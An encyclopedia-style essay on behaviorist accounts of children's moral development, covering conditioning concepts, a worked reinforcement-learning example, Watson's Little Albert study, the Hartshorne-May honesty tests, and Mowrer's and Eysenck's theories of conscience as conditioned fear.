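# The Rise and Fall of Behaviorist Accounts of Children's Moral Development

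## What it means to explain morality by reinforcement

Behaviorism is the school of psychology that explains conduct by observable stimuli, responses and consequences instead of mental states. It arose early in the twentieth century, and John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner became its main figures in the United States. From about 1913 to the 1960s, many psychologists held the behaviorist view that children become moral by conditioning. On this view, reward and punishment shape what a child does, and conscience is a learned fear. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the American Lawrence Kohlberg held instead that children construct their own moral understanding in an ordered series of ways of thinking, and their work drew much of the field away from the older view. The idea that reward forms values survived elsewhere and reappeared in 2022 in shard theory, an account of how reward shapes values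 in people and AI systems.

Behaviorists hoped to find laws of learning that would let them predict and control behavior, and they looked for those laws mostly in animals. According to James Madison University's *Behavioral Approach*, a chapter of a textbook on child development, they assumed that some of what they found in animals would apply to people. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, wrote in 1938 that a rat choosing its way through a maze could reveal everything important in psychology except matters that involve society and words. This is a large exception for an account of morality, which involves both.

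### The vocabulary of conditioning

In classical conditioning, a neutral stimulus comes to trigger a reaction after being repeatedly paired with a stimulus that already triggers it. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov presented a sound along with food until the sound alone made an animal salivate. Similarly, a toddler who cries because injections hurt will, after a few visits to the clinic, cry when a person in a white coat comes in. Only the reaction to the coat is learned, and the toddler did nothing to cause the injections.

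Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an act make it more or less frequent. In his standard demonstration, described in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), Skinner opened a food tray whenever a hungry pigeon raised its head above a chosen line. Within a minute or two the bird seldom lowered its head below that line. A two-year-old who says "please", gets a biscuit and then says "please" more often has changed in the same way. Skinner objected to saying that the bird "learns that it will get food", because an observer sees only that a movement has become more frequent. He used the word "operant" for a whole class of acts with a common effect. By that standard, "sharing" includes handing over a toy, splitting a biscuit and taking turns on a swing, whatever the child had in mind.

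Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the act it follows more likely. It can add something pleasant, such as a biscuit, or take away something unpleasant, as when a father stops nagging once his son picks up his blocks. The second kind is called negative reinforcement, and people often confuse it with punishment. Punishment adds something unpleasant, such as a scolding, or takes away something pleasant, such as a favorite toy. Skinner doubted that punishment removes a habit. He thought it strengthens whatever else the child does to stay out of trouble, and that the old act may return in full strength if the punishments stop.

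For Skinner, the only way to tell whether an event is a reinforcer is to make it depend on an act and see whether the act becomes more frequent. He denied that this is circular, since sorting events by their effects is an ordinary empirical procedure. The reasoning would become circular only if someone added that the event strengthened the act because it was reinforcing. This seems right, but it means that a behaviorist explaining morality cannot say in advance that praise will make a particular child kinder, or that a scolding will make the child behave. Skinner himself mentions the child who misbehaves "just to get attention", and for that child a scolding may well be a reward.

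Extinction is the decline of an act once reinforcement stops. In Skinner's example, a child's tricycle no longer responds to pedaling. The child stops pedaling, possibly with a tantrum, then tries again before giving up. Skinner recommended that parents use extinction by ignoring bad behavior that is reinforced by the reaction it gets. Extinction differs from forgetting, in which the effect of reinforcement fades only because time passes. Pigeons given no chance to respond for six years, about half their normal lifespan, still responded at length when they got one.

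After rewards stop, an act that was rewarded only now and then lasts longer than one that was rewarded every time, even if both received the same number of rewards. After some irregular schedules, a pigeon made as many as 10,000 responses before it had almost stopped. Skinner applied this principle directly to children's good behavior. Parents normally praise irregularly, so a behaviorist has some reason to expect good habits to outlast the praise.

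Generalization is the spread of a learned response to situations that resemble the one in which it was learned. A girl who has learned to share with her brother at home may share with a cousin, and less readily with a stranger at the playground. Estes, in *Mathematical Learning Theory*, gives the example of a student who studies at home and takes the test in a classroom. Clark L. Hull, the leading learning theorist of the 1940s, assumed that the more the two situations differ, the weaker the habit will be on such a test. Moral training depends heavily on generalization, because parents teach honesty at home and hope their children will also be honest at school.

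A secondary reinforcer (Skinner wrote "conditioned reinforcer") is an event that gains its power to reinforce by accompanying another reinforcer. If a light comes on each time a pigeon gets food, the light itself will strengthen whatever the pigeon does to turn it on. For children the important secondary reinforcers are social. A parent's attention is followed by food, comfort and play, and approval is followed by even more of these, so a smile or the word "good" becomes a reward in itself. Because approval goes with so many good things, it works whether or not the child is hungry. Skinner added that such reinforcers keep working after the original goods stop accompanying them, so people seek approval for its own sake. He also reported that the light quickly loses its power once the food stops. He did not explain why approval should keep its power when the light does not, and a theory that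 bases children's goodness on approval needs that explanation.

### What a theory of moral development must explain

Psychologists who study how children become moral have mostly studied internalization, in which a child comes to follow a rule even when nobody is watching and the child expects no reward or penalty. The encyclopedia article *Moral Development*, a survey from the 1960s, divides internalization into three aspects: conduct, emotion and judgment. The conduct aspect is resistance to temptation. To study this, a researcher leaves a child alone with a chance to cheat or to touch something forbidden, and records whether, or for how long, the child keeps the rule. The emotional aspect is guilt, meaning remorse, self-criticism and anxiety after breaking a rule. The judgment aspect is the ability to judge by the rule and to justify it to oneself and others.

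Later researchers kept roughly the same division. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, describe conscience as emotion, conduct and cognition, and the first two can be observed early. They recorded toddlers' distress after the child had caused damage or hurt someone, then watched whether the same children, with no adult supervising, kept up a dull task, left forbidden objects alone, and played a game by its rules. Distress and rule-keeping were separate dispositions with a moderate correlation, and together they accounted for less than half of the variation in each measure. So a theory that explained guilt perfectly would still leave much of children's conduct unexplained. They also separated children who eagerly took up a parent's request from children who obeyed only while the parent kept up the pressure. The eager children were the ones who behaved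 well when nobody was there, which suggests that obedience in front of a parent is a poor measure of internalization.

The three aspects also change differently with age. According to *Moral Development*, experimental tests of honesty show no clear rise from the preschool years to adolescence, and tests of guilt show little change except a fairly rapid one between eight and twelve. Moral judgment does show clear trends. The survey relies heavily on Kohlberg's own research, which helps explain why its clearest trends are in judgment, his subject. The lack of a clear rise in honesty is still a problem for everyone, since a twelve-year-old has had many more years of reward and punishment than a four-year-old.

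Conditioning can help explain conduct and guilt. In Skinner's account of duty, a person who has been punished for not doing something finds doing anything else unpleasant, and escapes the unpleasantness (the "guilt", which Skinner kept in quotation marks) by doing the required thing. He compared this to a draft horse that speeds up to get away from the whip, and remarked that no moral question need be involved. *Moral Development* uses a similar example to draw the opposite lesson. Trainers have taught dogs and rats to "resist temptation" in particular situations, yet nobody finds it useful to speak of the morality of a dog or a rat, because anxiety at certain cues holds the animal back, not regard for a rule. It would be no more useful to speak of the morality of a child who kept a rule for the same reason. Skinner saw the likeness between child and animal as a discovery, while his critics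 think it shows that he left the moral part out.

The two sides disagree most about judgment. Killen and Smetana (2015) note that researchers on moral judgment take their definition of morality mainly from deontological philosophers, who, like Kant, ground right and wrong in duties and principles. By this definition, a child who does the right thing but cannot give a reason for it is only partly developed morally.

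### A worked example: praise for sharing

In 1951 Robert Bush, a physicist who had turned to psychology, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published a rule that expresses this vocabulary in arithmetic. Niv's *Reinforcement learning in the brain* describes it as one of the first detailed formal accounts of learning. *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1953) applied the approach to dogs in avoidance training, rats in a simple maze, and people learning words or choosing between two options. None of these cases involved sharing, so what follows illustrates the rule but is not evidence for it.

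Let *p* be the probability that a child shares a toy when the opportunity comes up. The rule, in the form that Estes gives, has two parts:

- after a reward, *p* rises by *c* × (1 − *p*);
- after an act that brings no reward, *p* falls by *c* × *p*.

The constant *c* lies between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of learning. Coufal (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model for Simple Learning*, explains the form of the rule. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so *p* can rise by at most 1 − *p* and fall by at most *p*. Each experience moves *p* a fixed fraction of the remaining distance toward 1 or 0.

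If a child shares with probability *p* = 0.10, is praised for every act of sharing, and *c* is 0.2, the first praise adds 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.18, and raises *p* to 0.28. The second adds 0.2 × 0.72 and raises it to 0.42. The third raises it to 0.54. The steps shrink as *p* grows, and after ten praised acts the child shares about nine times in ten.

Suppose the adults then stop noticing when the child shares. Each act of sharing that goes without praise lowers *p* by a fifth, so it drops from 0.54 to 0.43, then 0.35, then 0.28, which is about where it stood after the first praise. If praise is the only reinforcer, a child who behaves well in private therefore becomes less likely to do so again. To explain good conduct that no one sees, a behaviorist must find some consequence that is still present when the adults have gone. Conditioned fear was one candidate in later theories.

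Learning also starts slowly. If refusing to share leaves *p* unchanged, a child who starts at 0.10 needs an average of ten opportunities to earn the first praise and about sixteen to earn the third. On this view, parents save time by prompting a child to share.

Two variations make the rule more applicable to ordinary families. If adults praise a random half of the child's acts of sharing, *p* drifts toward one half and then fluctuates around it. Estes calls the general result probability matching, and experimenters have confirmed it under some very simple conditions. The child may also lose something by sharing, such as a turn with the toy. Coufal writes the rule so that a gain with constant *a* and a loss with constant *b* act on the same occasion, and *p* then settles at *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.2 for the praise and *b* is 0.05 for the lost turn, the child ends up sharing four times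 in five. If the two constants are equal, the child ends up sharing half the time, however long the training lasts.

The simple rule fails to account for one of Skinner's own findings. It has the Markov property, meaning that the next value of *p* depends only on the present value and on what happens now. Two children who both stand at 0.54 should therefore lose the habit at the same speed, even if one was praised constantly and the other occasionally. But Skinner reported that resistance to extinction cannot be predicted from the present probability, and that occasional reward produces the more durable habit. One could let *c* vary with the child's history, but then the history would explain the difference in durability and the rule would only track changes in *p*.

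The rule's most important feature for explaining morality is that it takes only the act and its consequence as input and leaves out the child's reasons. Suppose one boy hands over a truck because his friend is crying and another does it because the teacher is looking. If both start with the same *p* and both hear "good boy", the rule gives both the same *p* afterward. A behaviorist can recover part of the difference by saying that tears control the first boy's act and the teacher's presence controls the second's, which correctly predicts that they will behave differently when the teacher leaves the room. But this does not account for a boy who can say why taking the truck back would be unfair. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment* reports that some psychologists think the reasoning behind an act is critical to whether it is moral at all, and for them the rule omits what it was supposed to explain.

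Skinner would not have considered this a loss. He treated "interest", "discouragement" and "a sense of achievement" as explanatory fictions, names for a history of reinforcement that people mistake for causes of behavior, and he would presumably have said the same of a child's reasons. But however one defines morality, Estes writes that Bush and Mosteller's approach could not account for many forms of human learning. The neuroscientist D. O. Hebb had identified part of the reason by 1949. Human adults often learn abruptly, by reorganizing what they already know, as when someone struggling with a programming technique suddenly grasps the key relationship. Hebb allowed that immature organisms learn more gradually, so the linear rule may suit a toddler better than a ten-year-old.

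## Watson's conditioned emotions and the honesty tests, 1913 to 1930

### Watson's program

Watson had spent nearly twelve years experimenting on animals when he argued, in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), that psychologists should stop studying consciousness. Their main method was introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own sensations and feelings. When two laboratories disagreed, each could blame the other's observers, and Watson thought no natural science could work that way. He wanted psychologists to predict and control behavior, and to study people and animals by comparable methods. In a finished psychology, they could predict the response from the stimulus and work back from the response to the stimulus. Teachers, physicians and jurists would then have results they could use.

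"Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It" (1913) contains nothing about children's morals. It does mention judgment and reasoning, but Watson admitted that behaviorists could not yet study them and proposed setting them aside for a time. He guessed that thinking consists of faint movements of the speech muscles, which would make it as mechanical as any other habit. A child working out why a lie is unfair would then be exercising a speech habit. Watson had no experiment to support this guess, and he thought the methods for testing it were far off.

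Watson turned to infants a few years later. As Harris recounts in *Whatever Happened to Little Albert?* (1979), Watson and J. J. B. Morgan proposed in 1917 that people are born with only three emotions: fear, rage and love. A loud sound triggers fear in an infant, and restraining the infant triggers rage. They suggested that conditioning explains how adults come to have feelings about thousands of things.

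By 1924, when Watson published *Behaviorism*, he credited learning with almost everything a child comes to do. Horowitz (1992), in *John B. Watson's Legacy*, describes his model of development as very simple. It had no stages, and the principles of learning were the same at every age. He accepted that children inherit different bodies but held that training decides what they do with them. In his best-known claim, which begins "Give me a dozen healthy infants", Watson wrote that if he could control their whole world, he would guarantee to train any one of them, chosen at random, to be a doctor, lawyer, artist, merchant, beggar or thief, whatever the child's talents and ancestry. People who quote this usually leave out what comes next: "I am going beyond my facts and I admit it". He added that his opponents had been doing the same for thousands of years.

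That list includes a thief, so the claim covers morals as well as careers. If training alone can make any healthy infant a thief, then an honest person's honesty must also come from training. On this view, character is only the habits and emotional attachments a child has picked up, and conscience is only the part of them that makes wrongdoing unpleasant. Horowitz reports that Watson wanted adults to condition a child's emotions very carefully early in life, so that the child would grow up independent, self-reliant and unemotional. This ideal leaves little room for remorse or sympathy, which many people would consider central to moral character.

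### The Little Albert experiment

In *Conditioned Emotional Reactions*, Watson and Rayner (1920) tried to show emotional conditioning in a single infant. Rosalie Rayner was Watson's graduate student at Johns Hopkins University. The infant, whom they called Albert B., had lived almost from birth in a children's hospital where his mother was a wet nurse. They chose him largely because he was "stolid and unemotional", and they thought the experiment would do him relatively little harm. They still hesitated, but comforted themselves that he would pick up such fears anyway once he left the nursery.

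At about nine months, Albert showed no fear of a white rat, a rabbit, a dog, a monkey, several masks, cotton wool or burning newspapers. Then one experimenter held his attention while the other struck a steel bar with a hammer behind him. He started violently at the first two blows and cried at the third. Classical conditioning requires a stimulus that already triggers the response, here the noise, and one that does not, here the rat.

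The pairings began when Albert was eleven months and three days old. He reached for the rat, and as his hand touched it the experimenter struck the bar. Albert jumped and fell forward. The second time, he did the same and whimpered. A week later he reached for the rat hesitantly and drew back his hand when it nosed him. After three more pairings he whimpered at the sight of the rat alone. After another two, seven in all, he cried as soon as he saw it and crawled away so fast that the experimenters had trouble catching him before he reached the edge of the table.

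Five days later Watson and Rayner tested whether Albert's fear had generalized. He still played happily with his wooden blocks, which they took to mean that he had not come to fear the room or the table. He crawled away from the rat and burst into tears at the rabbit. He shrank from the dog and later cried, and he also cried at a sealskin coat. Cotton wool bothered him less. He refused to touch Watson's hair and disliked a Santa Claus mask, but he played at once with the hair of two other observers.

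After another five days Albert's fear of the rat had weakened, so the experimenters paired the rat with the noise once more. They also paired the noise once with the rabbit and once with the dog. Then they carried Albert to a large lecture room, to see whether the fear would appear in a very different place. At first he showed no sudden fear of the rat and only a slight fear of the rabbit, though he cried at the dog. His reactions grew stronger after the experimenters showed him the rat and struck the bar again. Near the end the dog, silent until then, barked three times in Albert's face and startled the adults too.

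The last test came 31 days later, with no pairings in between. Albert let the rat crawl toward him, pulled away when it touched him, and covered his eyes when it climbed against his chest. He pushed the rabbit off with his feet, and about a minute later reached out and handled its ear. He cried at the dog, the mask and the coat. Watson and Rayner concluded that conditioned fears last longer than a month, though with some loss of intensity. They also gave their view that such fears "persist and modify personality throughout life", but a test after one month is weak evidence for this. Albert left the hospital on the day of the last test, before they could try to remove the fear.

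The experiment had nothing to do with right and wrong, but it appealed to people who wanted to explain conscience because it suggested how a child might learn to feel uneasy about doing something forbidden. If a forbidden cupboard replaced the rat and a parent's shout replaced the steel bar, the child would come to feel uneasy near the cupboard even when the parent was out. Generalization would extend the unease to similar cupboards. This would be one possible explanation of why children behave well when nobody is watching, since the unpleasant consequence would stay with them as a feeling.

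The analogy is imperfect, however, because in classical conditioning the noise comes whatever the child does, whereas a parent shouts because the child did something. Harris points out that Watson and Rayner used both procedures. On the first two trials they struck the bar when Albert touched the rat, so he may have learned not to touch it, much as he would from punishment. On at least four later trials the noise did not depend on anything he did. Nobody can tell from their notes how much of his behavior was fear of the rat and how much was a learned reluctance to reach for it. The difference matters for a theory of conscience because a child can stay out of the cupboard without feeling anything like guilt.

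### Why the evidence is weak

Harris's main criticism is that Albert was never very frightened. Soon after the extra pairing with the rat, he crawled away from it while gurgling and cooing. On the last day he both approached and avoided the rabbit. According to the notes, whenever Albert was upset he put his thumb in his mouth and stopped reacting, and at the last session the experimenters had to pull the thumb out repeatedly before they could get the fear reaction they wanted to film. Since thumb-sucking could stop Albert's fear, that fear is a poor model for a lifelong phobia and an even poorer one for a conscience.

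The evidence that Albert's fear generalized is also weaker than it looks. By the time of the last test, he had heard the noise together with the rabbit and the dog, so his reactions to them a month later are weak evidence that his fear of the rat had spread. Only the session before those pairings can count as evidence, and Harris argues that even there the range of objects was too narrow. The blocks were familiar toys, so they were not a fair test of whether he would fear any new object. Watson and Rayner relied on their own descriptions to measure fear, and they had no second infant who met the same animals at the same ages without the noise.

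Others tried Watson's method and mostly failed. According to Harris, Valentine (1930) looked for infants' fear of loud noises and did not find it. Bregman (1934) used a disagreeable noise with 15 infants and could not make any of them afraid of wooden and cloth objects. In an earlier attempt by English (1929), a child showed at most one worried look in some fifty trials, because the noise did not frighten the child. H. E. Jones (1930) did get lasting conditioning in an infant, but he used a mild electric current and measured changes in the skin. These results suggest that Watson's procedure depended on the particular noise, object and perhaps child, though they do not show that infants cannot learn fears.

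Watson made matters worse in a 1921 retelling with Rayner, by then his wife. He left out the session in which they paired the noise with the rabbit and the dog, so readers could mistake direct conditioning for strong generalization. Textbook writers added a happy ending, in which Watson cured Albert, and extra objects of fear, such as a cat, a white glove and a teddy bear. Harris judged that the original study produced "interesting but uninterpretable results", which seems fair.

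Researchers have also disputed who Albert was. In 2009 Beck, Levinson and Irons identified him as Douglas Merritte, a child who died in 1925. Fridlund, Goldie and colleagues, in *Little Albert*, then argued from Watson's film that the boy had substantial neurological deficits. If they were right, we could learn very little about ordinary children from the experiment. Powell, Digdon and colleagues, in *Correcting the Record on Watson, Rayner, and Little Albert*, found a better candidate in Albert Barger, the son of another wet nurse. Watson and Rayner gave Albert's weight at nine months as 21 pounds. Barger weighed just under 22 pounds at nearly that age and Merritte about 15. Barger also left the hospital at exactly the age Watson and Rayner reported. Hospital records describe him as generally healthy, so the experiment's problems probably lie in its design and not in the infant.

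### Jones and the removal of fear

Watson resigned from Johns Hopkins in 1920, after the university learned of his affair with Rayner, and went into advertising. Mary Cover Jones took up the question he had left open, with his advice. *A Laboratory Study of Fear* (Jones, 1924) describes Peter, a boy of two years and ten months who was afraid of a white rat, a rabbit, a fur coat, feathers and cotton wool, but not of wooden toys. Nobody knew how his fear had begun.

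Jones first had Peter play with three children who were not afraid of the rabbit. In seven sessions Peter went from terror to patting the rabbit on the back. Then he caught scarlet fever and was away for two months, and as he left the hospital a large dog jumped at him and his nurse. His fear returned to about its original level. Jones then added food. While Peter sat in a high chair eating something he liked, she brought the caged rabbit as near as she could without disturbing his meal. On March 10 he cried until the rabbit was 20 feet away. On April 29 he asked where it was, patted it and played with it on the window sill. He also lost his fear of cotton, feathers and the fur coat, although Jones had not worked on those, and he became much calmer about rats.

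This is better evidence than the Albert study, because Jones recorded a long series of sessions and the improvement was large. She also asked six psychology students and instructors to rank her 17 steps of "toleration" without knowing her order, and their rankings correlated with hers at 0.70 on average. But the study followed only one boy, and the food was not the only influence on him. Two of the sudden improvements came on days when another child approached or held the rabbit, and two more came when a student assistant whom Peter adored and called his "papa" was there.

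In a companion paper, *The Elimination of Children's Fears* (1924), Jones compared seven methods, drawing on a group of 70 children aged three months to seven years in a home for temporary care. She found unqualified success only when she paired the feared thing with food or let the child join other children who were unafraid. Fears did not reliably fade when left alone. One boy who had learned to tolerate a rat ran away again after nearly two months without seeing one. Ridicule from other children tended to entrench a fear. Jones admitted that she had rarely used any method in pure form, which limits what the comparison can show.

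Her results are relevant to moral training in two ways. First, talking could change what a child said without changing how she acted, and the honesty tests later found something similar. Jean, a girl in her fifth year, spent ten minutes a day for a week talking about rabbits, with stories, pictures and toys. She came to chat about them freely and even falsely boasted of having stroked one, but when the real rabbit appeared she ran about the room in distress. Second, a child could acquire or lose a fear by watching someone else. Vincent, aged 21 months, laughed at the rabbit until he saw another child cry at it, and then feared it for over two weeks. Jones thought conditioning was probably involved in all her methods, but Vincent acquired his fear without any noise or blow.

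### Advice to parents

In *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* (1928), Watson and his wife advised parents to treat children objectively and firmly, as if they were young adults. Moore (2017), in *John B. Watson's Classical S–R Behaviorism*, quotes the most famous passage: "Never hug or kiss them, never let them sit on your lap." If parents must kiss a child, they could do so once, on the forehead, at bedtime. They were to shake hands with the child in the morning and give a pat on the head for an extraordinarily good job at something difficult. Watson and his wife reasoned that love, like fear, is easy to condition, and that a child who becomes too attached to a parent will not learn to cope alone.

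The book was a best seller until Benjamin Spock's manual overtook it. Rosalie Watson generally followed the program with her own sons but expressed reservations about it in print. Horowitz surveyed 45 developmental psychologists, most of them senior. They disagreed with one another about nearly everything Watson had done, but those who commented on his child-rearing advice agreed that its extremism was regrettable.

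The advice also had no experimental support. Watson and Rayner had frightened one infant, but they had not tested whether hugging makes children dependent. The closest thing to evidence from Watson's circle suggests the opposite, since Peter seemed bravest when someone he loved was in the room. And if approval is a secondary reinforcer, as Skinner later held, a parent who withholds affection weakens the main tool for teaching good behavior. *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* also gave a misleading account of Albert. Harris notes that Watson began the story with the rabbit, so readers would think the fear of the rat had spread from it.

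### The honesty tests

The largest body of evidence on children's moral conduct in this period came from researchers who were not testing Watson's theory. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran the Character Education Inquiry at Columbia University and published its results between 1928 and 1930. They took character to be a set of virtues, such as honesty, and set out to measure whether thousands of American schoolchildren had them.

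Hartshorne and May measured honesty by whether children resisted temptation, usually the temptation to cheat. In one test, children marked their own papers from an answer key, unaware that the researchers had already copied their original answers. The researchers counted any improvement over the copy as cheating. Because the same child took several tests, they could check whether children who cheated in one also cheated in another.

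Children in the honesty tests behaved much less consistently than most people would expect. *Moral Development* reports that cheating in one situation was a poor predictor of cheating in another, and that children did not divide into cheaters and honest children. Most children cheated on some occasions but not on others, and scores formed a bell curve around a moderate amount of cheating.

Cheating depended mostly on the situation. Children cheated more when the risk of detection was low and when cheating took little effort. Those who cheated when it was risky also cheated when it was safe, so the children who held back seem to have been cautious more than honest. Children in some classrooms cheated a great deal, while apparently similar children in other classrooms at the same school cheated little. Hartshorne and May attributed the difference to the approval and example of the group. Middle-class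 children also tended to be more honest, which suggests that honesty was partly the standard of a particular group.

Scores on verbal tests of right and wrong correlated only weakly with conduct, and children who called cheating very bad were about as likely to cheat as children who were less strict about it. *Moral Development* suggests that a child who cheats to look good will also say pious things to look good. It also objects that Hartshorne and May mostly measured whether children gave the approved answer, not how they reasoned. Honesty correlated moderately with moral knowledge when the measure used was one on which scores rise with age. The tests therefore show that reciting a rule does little to make a child keep it, but they leave open whether understanding the rule does more.

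These findings suited a theory of specific habits. If a child's conduct depends on the cues and consequences present at the time, then copying in arithmetic and peeking during a party game are two habits with separate histories, and there is no reason to expect a child who does one to do the other. A behaviorist could add that adults punish only the cheating they detect, so they mostly teach children not to get caught, which would explain why the risk of detection mattered so much. The weak effect of moral knowledge fits too, since Watson had never given children's stated reasons a role in explaining their conduct.

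The results were a problem for anyone who hoped to train honesty as a general virtue. If honesty in one setting hardly predicts honesty in another, whatever children had learned about it at home or at school had apparently not carried over. The survey goes further, arguing that there is not much use in saying a child follows an internal rule such as "don't cheat" if the situation predicts what the child does and the rule does not. Kohlberg later used the same results to argue against trying to instill virtues by reward.

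The honesty tests do not clearly support Watson. Hartshorne and May measured how children behaved but did not observe how they had been trained. Generalization was also supposed to be a strength of conditioning. According to Watson and Rayner, Albert's fear spread from a rat to a coat within days, yet honesty that had been praised for years seemed hardly to spread from one classroom test to the next. A behaviorist can say that the situations were too different for the habit to carry over, but this explains the results only after the fact unless someone can predict which situations a child will find similar.

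The finding of inconsistency was itself too strong. The psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed the question of honesty in 1963 and concluded that there is some personal consistency in it after all. Part of the reason such a conclusion can sit alongside low correlations is statistical. A single test of cheating is a crude measure, affected by the child's mood, interest in the prize and seat in the room. Suppose that any two tests correlate at only 0.2. If each child takes *k* tests and the researcher averages them, the correlation between that average and the average of *k* other tests is

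*k* × 0.2 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.2).

For ten tests this comes to about 0.71. (The figure of 0.2 is an illustration, not Hartshorne and May's result.) A child's behavior on one test would then be a very poor guide to the next, but the ten tests together would be a good guide to how the child behaves in general. So children can have a weak but real disposition even when the situation strongly affects what they do. The risk finding also fits, because the amount of risk a child will accept is a stable difference between children.

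*Moral Development* accepts Burton's conclusion but doubts that the stable part of honesty is a conscience. In both experiments and ratings, honesty goes with intelligence, the ability to wait for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one now, and steady attention on simple tasks. A child's behavior on such tasks predicts honesty about as well as behavior in other honesty tests does. If this is right, teaching a child to wait and concentrate may do as much for the child's honesty as punishing lies. Watson could have accepted that, since children can also learn to wait and concentrate, but this account gives no special place to the conditioned fear of doing wrong.

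## Conscience as conditioned fear, 1940 to 1970

Watson and Rayner's experiment suggested how a child might come to feel uneasy about a forbidden thing, but it did not explain how that unease would make the child behave well, since many things frighten children without making them obedient. Between about 1940 and 1970, several American and British psychologists tried to fill this gap. They were stimulus-response theorists, who explained behavior by learned connections between stimuli and responses. Unlike Watson, many of them took Freud seriously. They accepted his view that children adopt their parents' prohibitions early in life and then punish themselves with guilt, and they tried to restate it in terms of experiments on rats and dogs. Like Freud's followers, they assumed that children behave well to avoid guilt.

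In 1948, Neal Miller of Yale University published an experiment in which he gave rats electric shocks in a white compartment and let them escape into a black one. Later he put them back in the white compartment without shocks and closed the door, which opened only if a rat turned a small wheel. Many learned to turn it. Since there was no longer a shock to escape, Miller concluded that the rats were escaping their own fear and that relief from fear reinforced the turning. Behaviorists needed to explain what could still reward a child's good behavior after the adults had gone, and this offered an answer.

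### Mowrer's mechanism

O. Hobart Mowrer, who had worked at Yale in the 1930s, applied the same idea to punishment. Richard Solomon, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the reasoning in his 1963 presidential address to the Eastern Psychological Association. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) describes two rats in a six-foot alley. An experimenter shocks one rat unless it reaches the far end within five seconds of a gate opening, and it learns to run. The other rat has already learned to run to the far end for food. The experimenter then takes away the food and shocks the rat in the alley, and it soon stays where it started. Psychologists call the running "active avoidance" and the staying put "passive avoidance".

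Mowrer thought both rats learned in the same way. Each comes to fear certain cues, and relief reinforces "whatever action (or inaction) eliminates the fear". Only the source of the cues differs. The rat that learns to run fears an external cue, such as the opening gate, while the rat that learns to stay put fears cues from its own behavior.

Mowrer's theory helps explain conscience because a child's own movements can become warning signals. Suppose a girl reaches into a biscuit jar and her mother slaps her hand. The slap triggers fear, which attaches to whatever came just before it, including the sight of the jar and the feeling of her arm stretching out. The next day she is alone in the kitchen and starts to reach again. The feeling of reaching brings back some of the fear. She pulls her hand back, the fear fades, and the relief makes her more likely to pull back next time. Mowrer's theory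 explains duties in much the same way as Skinner's does, except that Mowrer treated fear as a cause.

Other psychologists explained the same facts differently. As Solomon notes, Dinsmoor argued in 1955 that the concept of fear was unnecessary, because an animal could simply find the cues for a punished act unpleasant and do whatever changed them. Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, lists several other proposals, including that punishment works through the movements it forces on the animal. Nobody had shown that only Mowrer's explanation fitted the facts, and the case for applying it to children depended partly on how well it matched what people say about feeling guilty.

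### Could the fear last?

A conditioned fear should fade if nothing bad happens again. A girl who sometimes took a biscuit and got away with it would therefore gradually lose the fear that served as her conscience. Skinner thought the problem was worse, since he believed punishment suppresses behavior only temporarily.

Solomon called Skinner's view a legend. Skinner had relied partly on a 1938 experiment in which a lever slapped a rat's paw, and Solomon replied that the result depends on how strong the punishment is. As experimenters increased the shock to rats, cats and dogs from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, the effect ranged from arousal alone, through temporary and partial suppression, to complete suppression with no recovery. Solomon admired Skinner's kindness but thought the scientific basis for his conclusion was "shabby". At the end of his address, Solomon also said that psychologists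 knew far too little about punishment to choose between the competing views, and that he had overstated some of his own conclusions.

Solomon suggested that the effects of punishment last longer when it teaches the animal something else to do as well as fear. Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever for food and gets a brief, strong shock. It jumps and lets go of the lever within a fifth of a second, and the shock is over. The rat has learned to fear the lever, but its jump was a reflex, and Solomon doubted that relief from shock could reinforce a reflex. He and Turner had found that people quickly learned to avoid shock by moving a knob but often failed to learn when they had to twitch a toe. Once the shocks stop, the rat's fear should fade and it should go back to pressing. If the shock continues until the rat huddles in a corner, the rat learns to huddle as well as to fear the lever, and both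 would have to fade before it pressed the lever again. Solomon had not yet run this experiment. If he was right, a slap that only makes a child flinch would have less effect than disapproval that continues until the child puts the lid back on the jar.

Solomon had better evidence that rewarding an alternative helps. Whiting and Mowrer (1943) rewarded rats for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had stopped using it, the experimenters opened another route to food, and the rats did not return to the old one. In Solomon's own laboratory, he and his colleagues swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When the puppies later had only horsemeat, they starved to death rather than eat it, although they ate pellets eagerly whenever they could get them. Solomon called these observations preliminary, but he thought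 the method could produce "a highly reliable dog or child".

The puppies are an odd model of moral success, since a sensible rule about food would include an exception for starvation. Their behavior shows that fear can be strong enough to make an animal keep a rule, and that an animal that doesn't understand the rule's purpose may keep it even when starving.

Solomon also described how punishment can backfire. In one set of experiments, cats that received a shock while eating became afraid to eat. If the shock came first and signaled that food was available, the cats began eating within five seconds, apparently with a normal appetite. So the effect of a punishment depends on what comes just before and after it. Solomon suggested that an animal might even persist in a punished act if a reward regularly followed the punishment. By the same reasoning, a parent who always cuddles a child straight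 after a spanking may make the spanking a signal for affection.

### Eysenck and differences between children

Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, took up Mowrer's account around 1960 and described conscience as a conditioned reflex. To explain why children with similar upbringings turn out so differently, he proposed that introverted people acquire conditioned responses quickly and extraverted people slowly. The same number of scoldings would therefore give an introverted child a stricter conscience than an extraverted one. In *Crime and Personality* (1964) he used this idea to explain why some people become criminals.

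Eysenck also suggested how fear could spread from one misdeed to another. Parents use the same word, "naughty", for hitting, lying and stealing. On his account, the fear attaches to the word and spreads to any act the child learns to call naughty. This was a clever addition, because ordinary generalization depends on similarity, and hitting and lying have few physical features in common. But if labels spread fear so easily, children who knew that cheating was "bad" should have been more consistently honest than Hartshorne and May found them.

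The evidence for Eysenck's theory is mixed. David Lykken reported in 1957 that psychopaths, people with little guilt or concern for others, were worse than other people at learning to avoid errors that brought a shock. This fits the idea that a weak capacity for conditioned fear leads to a weak conscience. *Moral Development* also reports that pathologically delinquent children score much lower than others on tests of guilt and moral judgment. However, researchers did not consistently find that criminals were more extraverted than other people.

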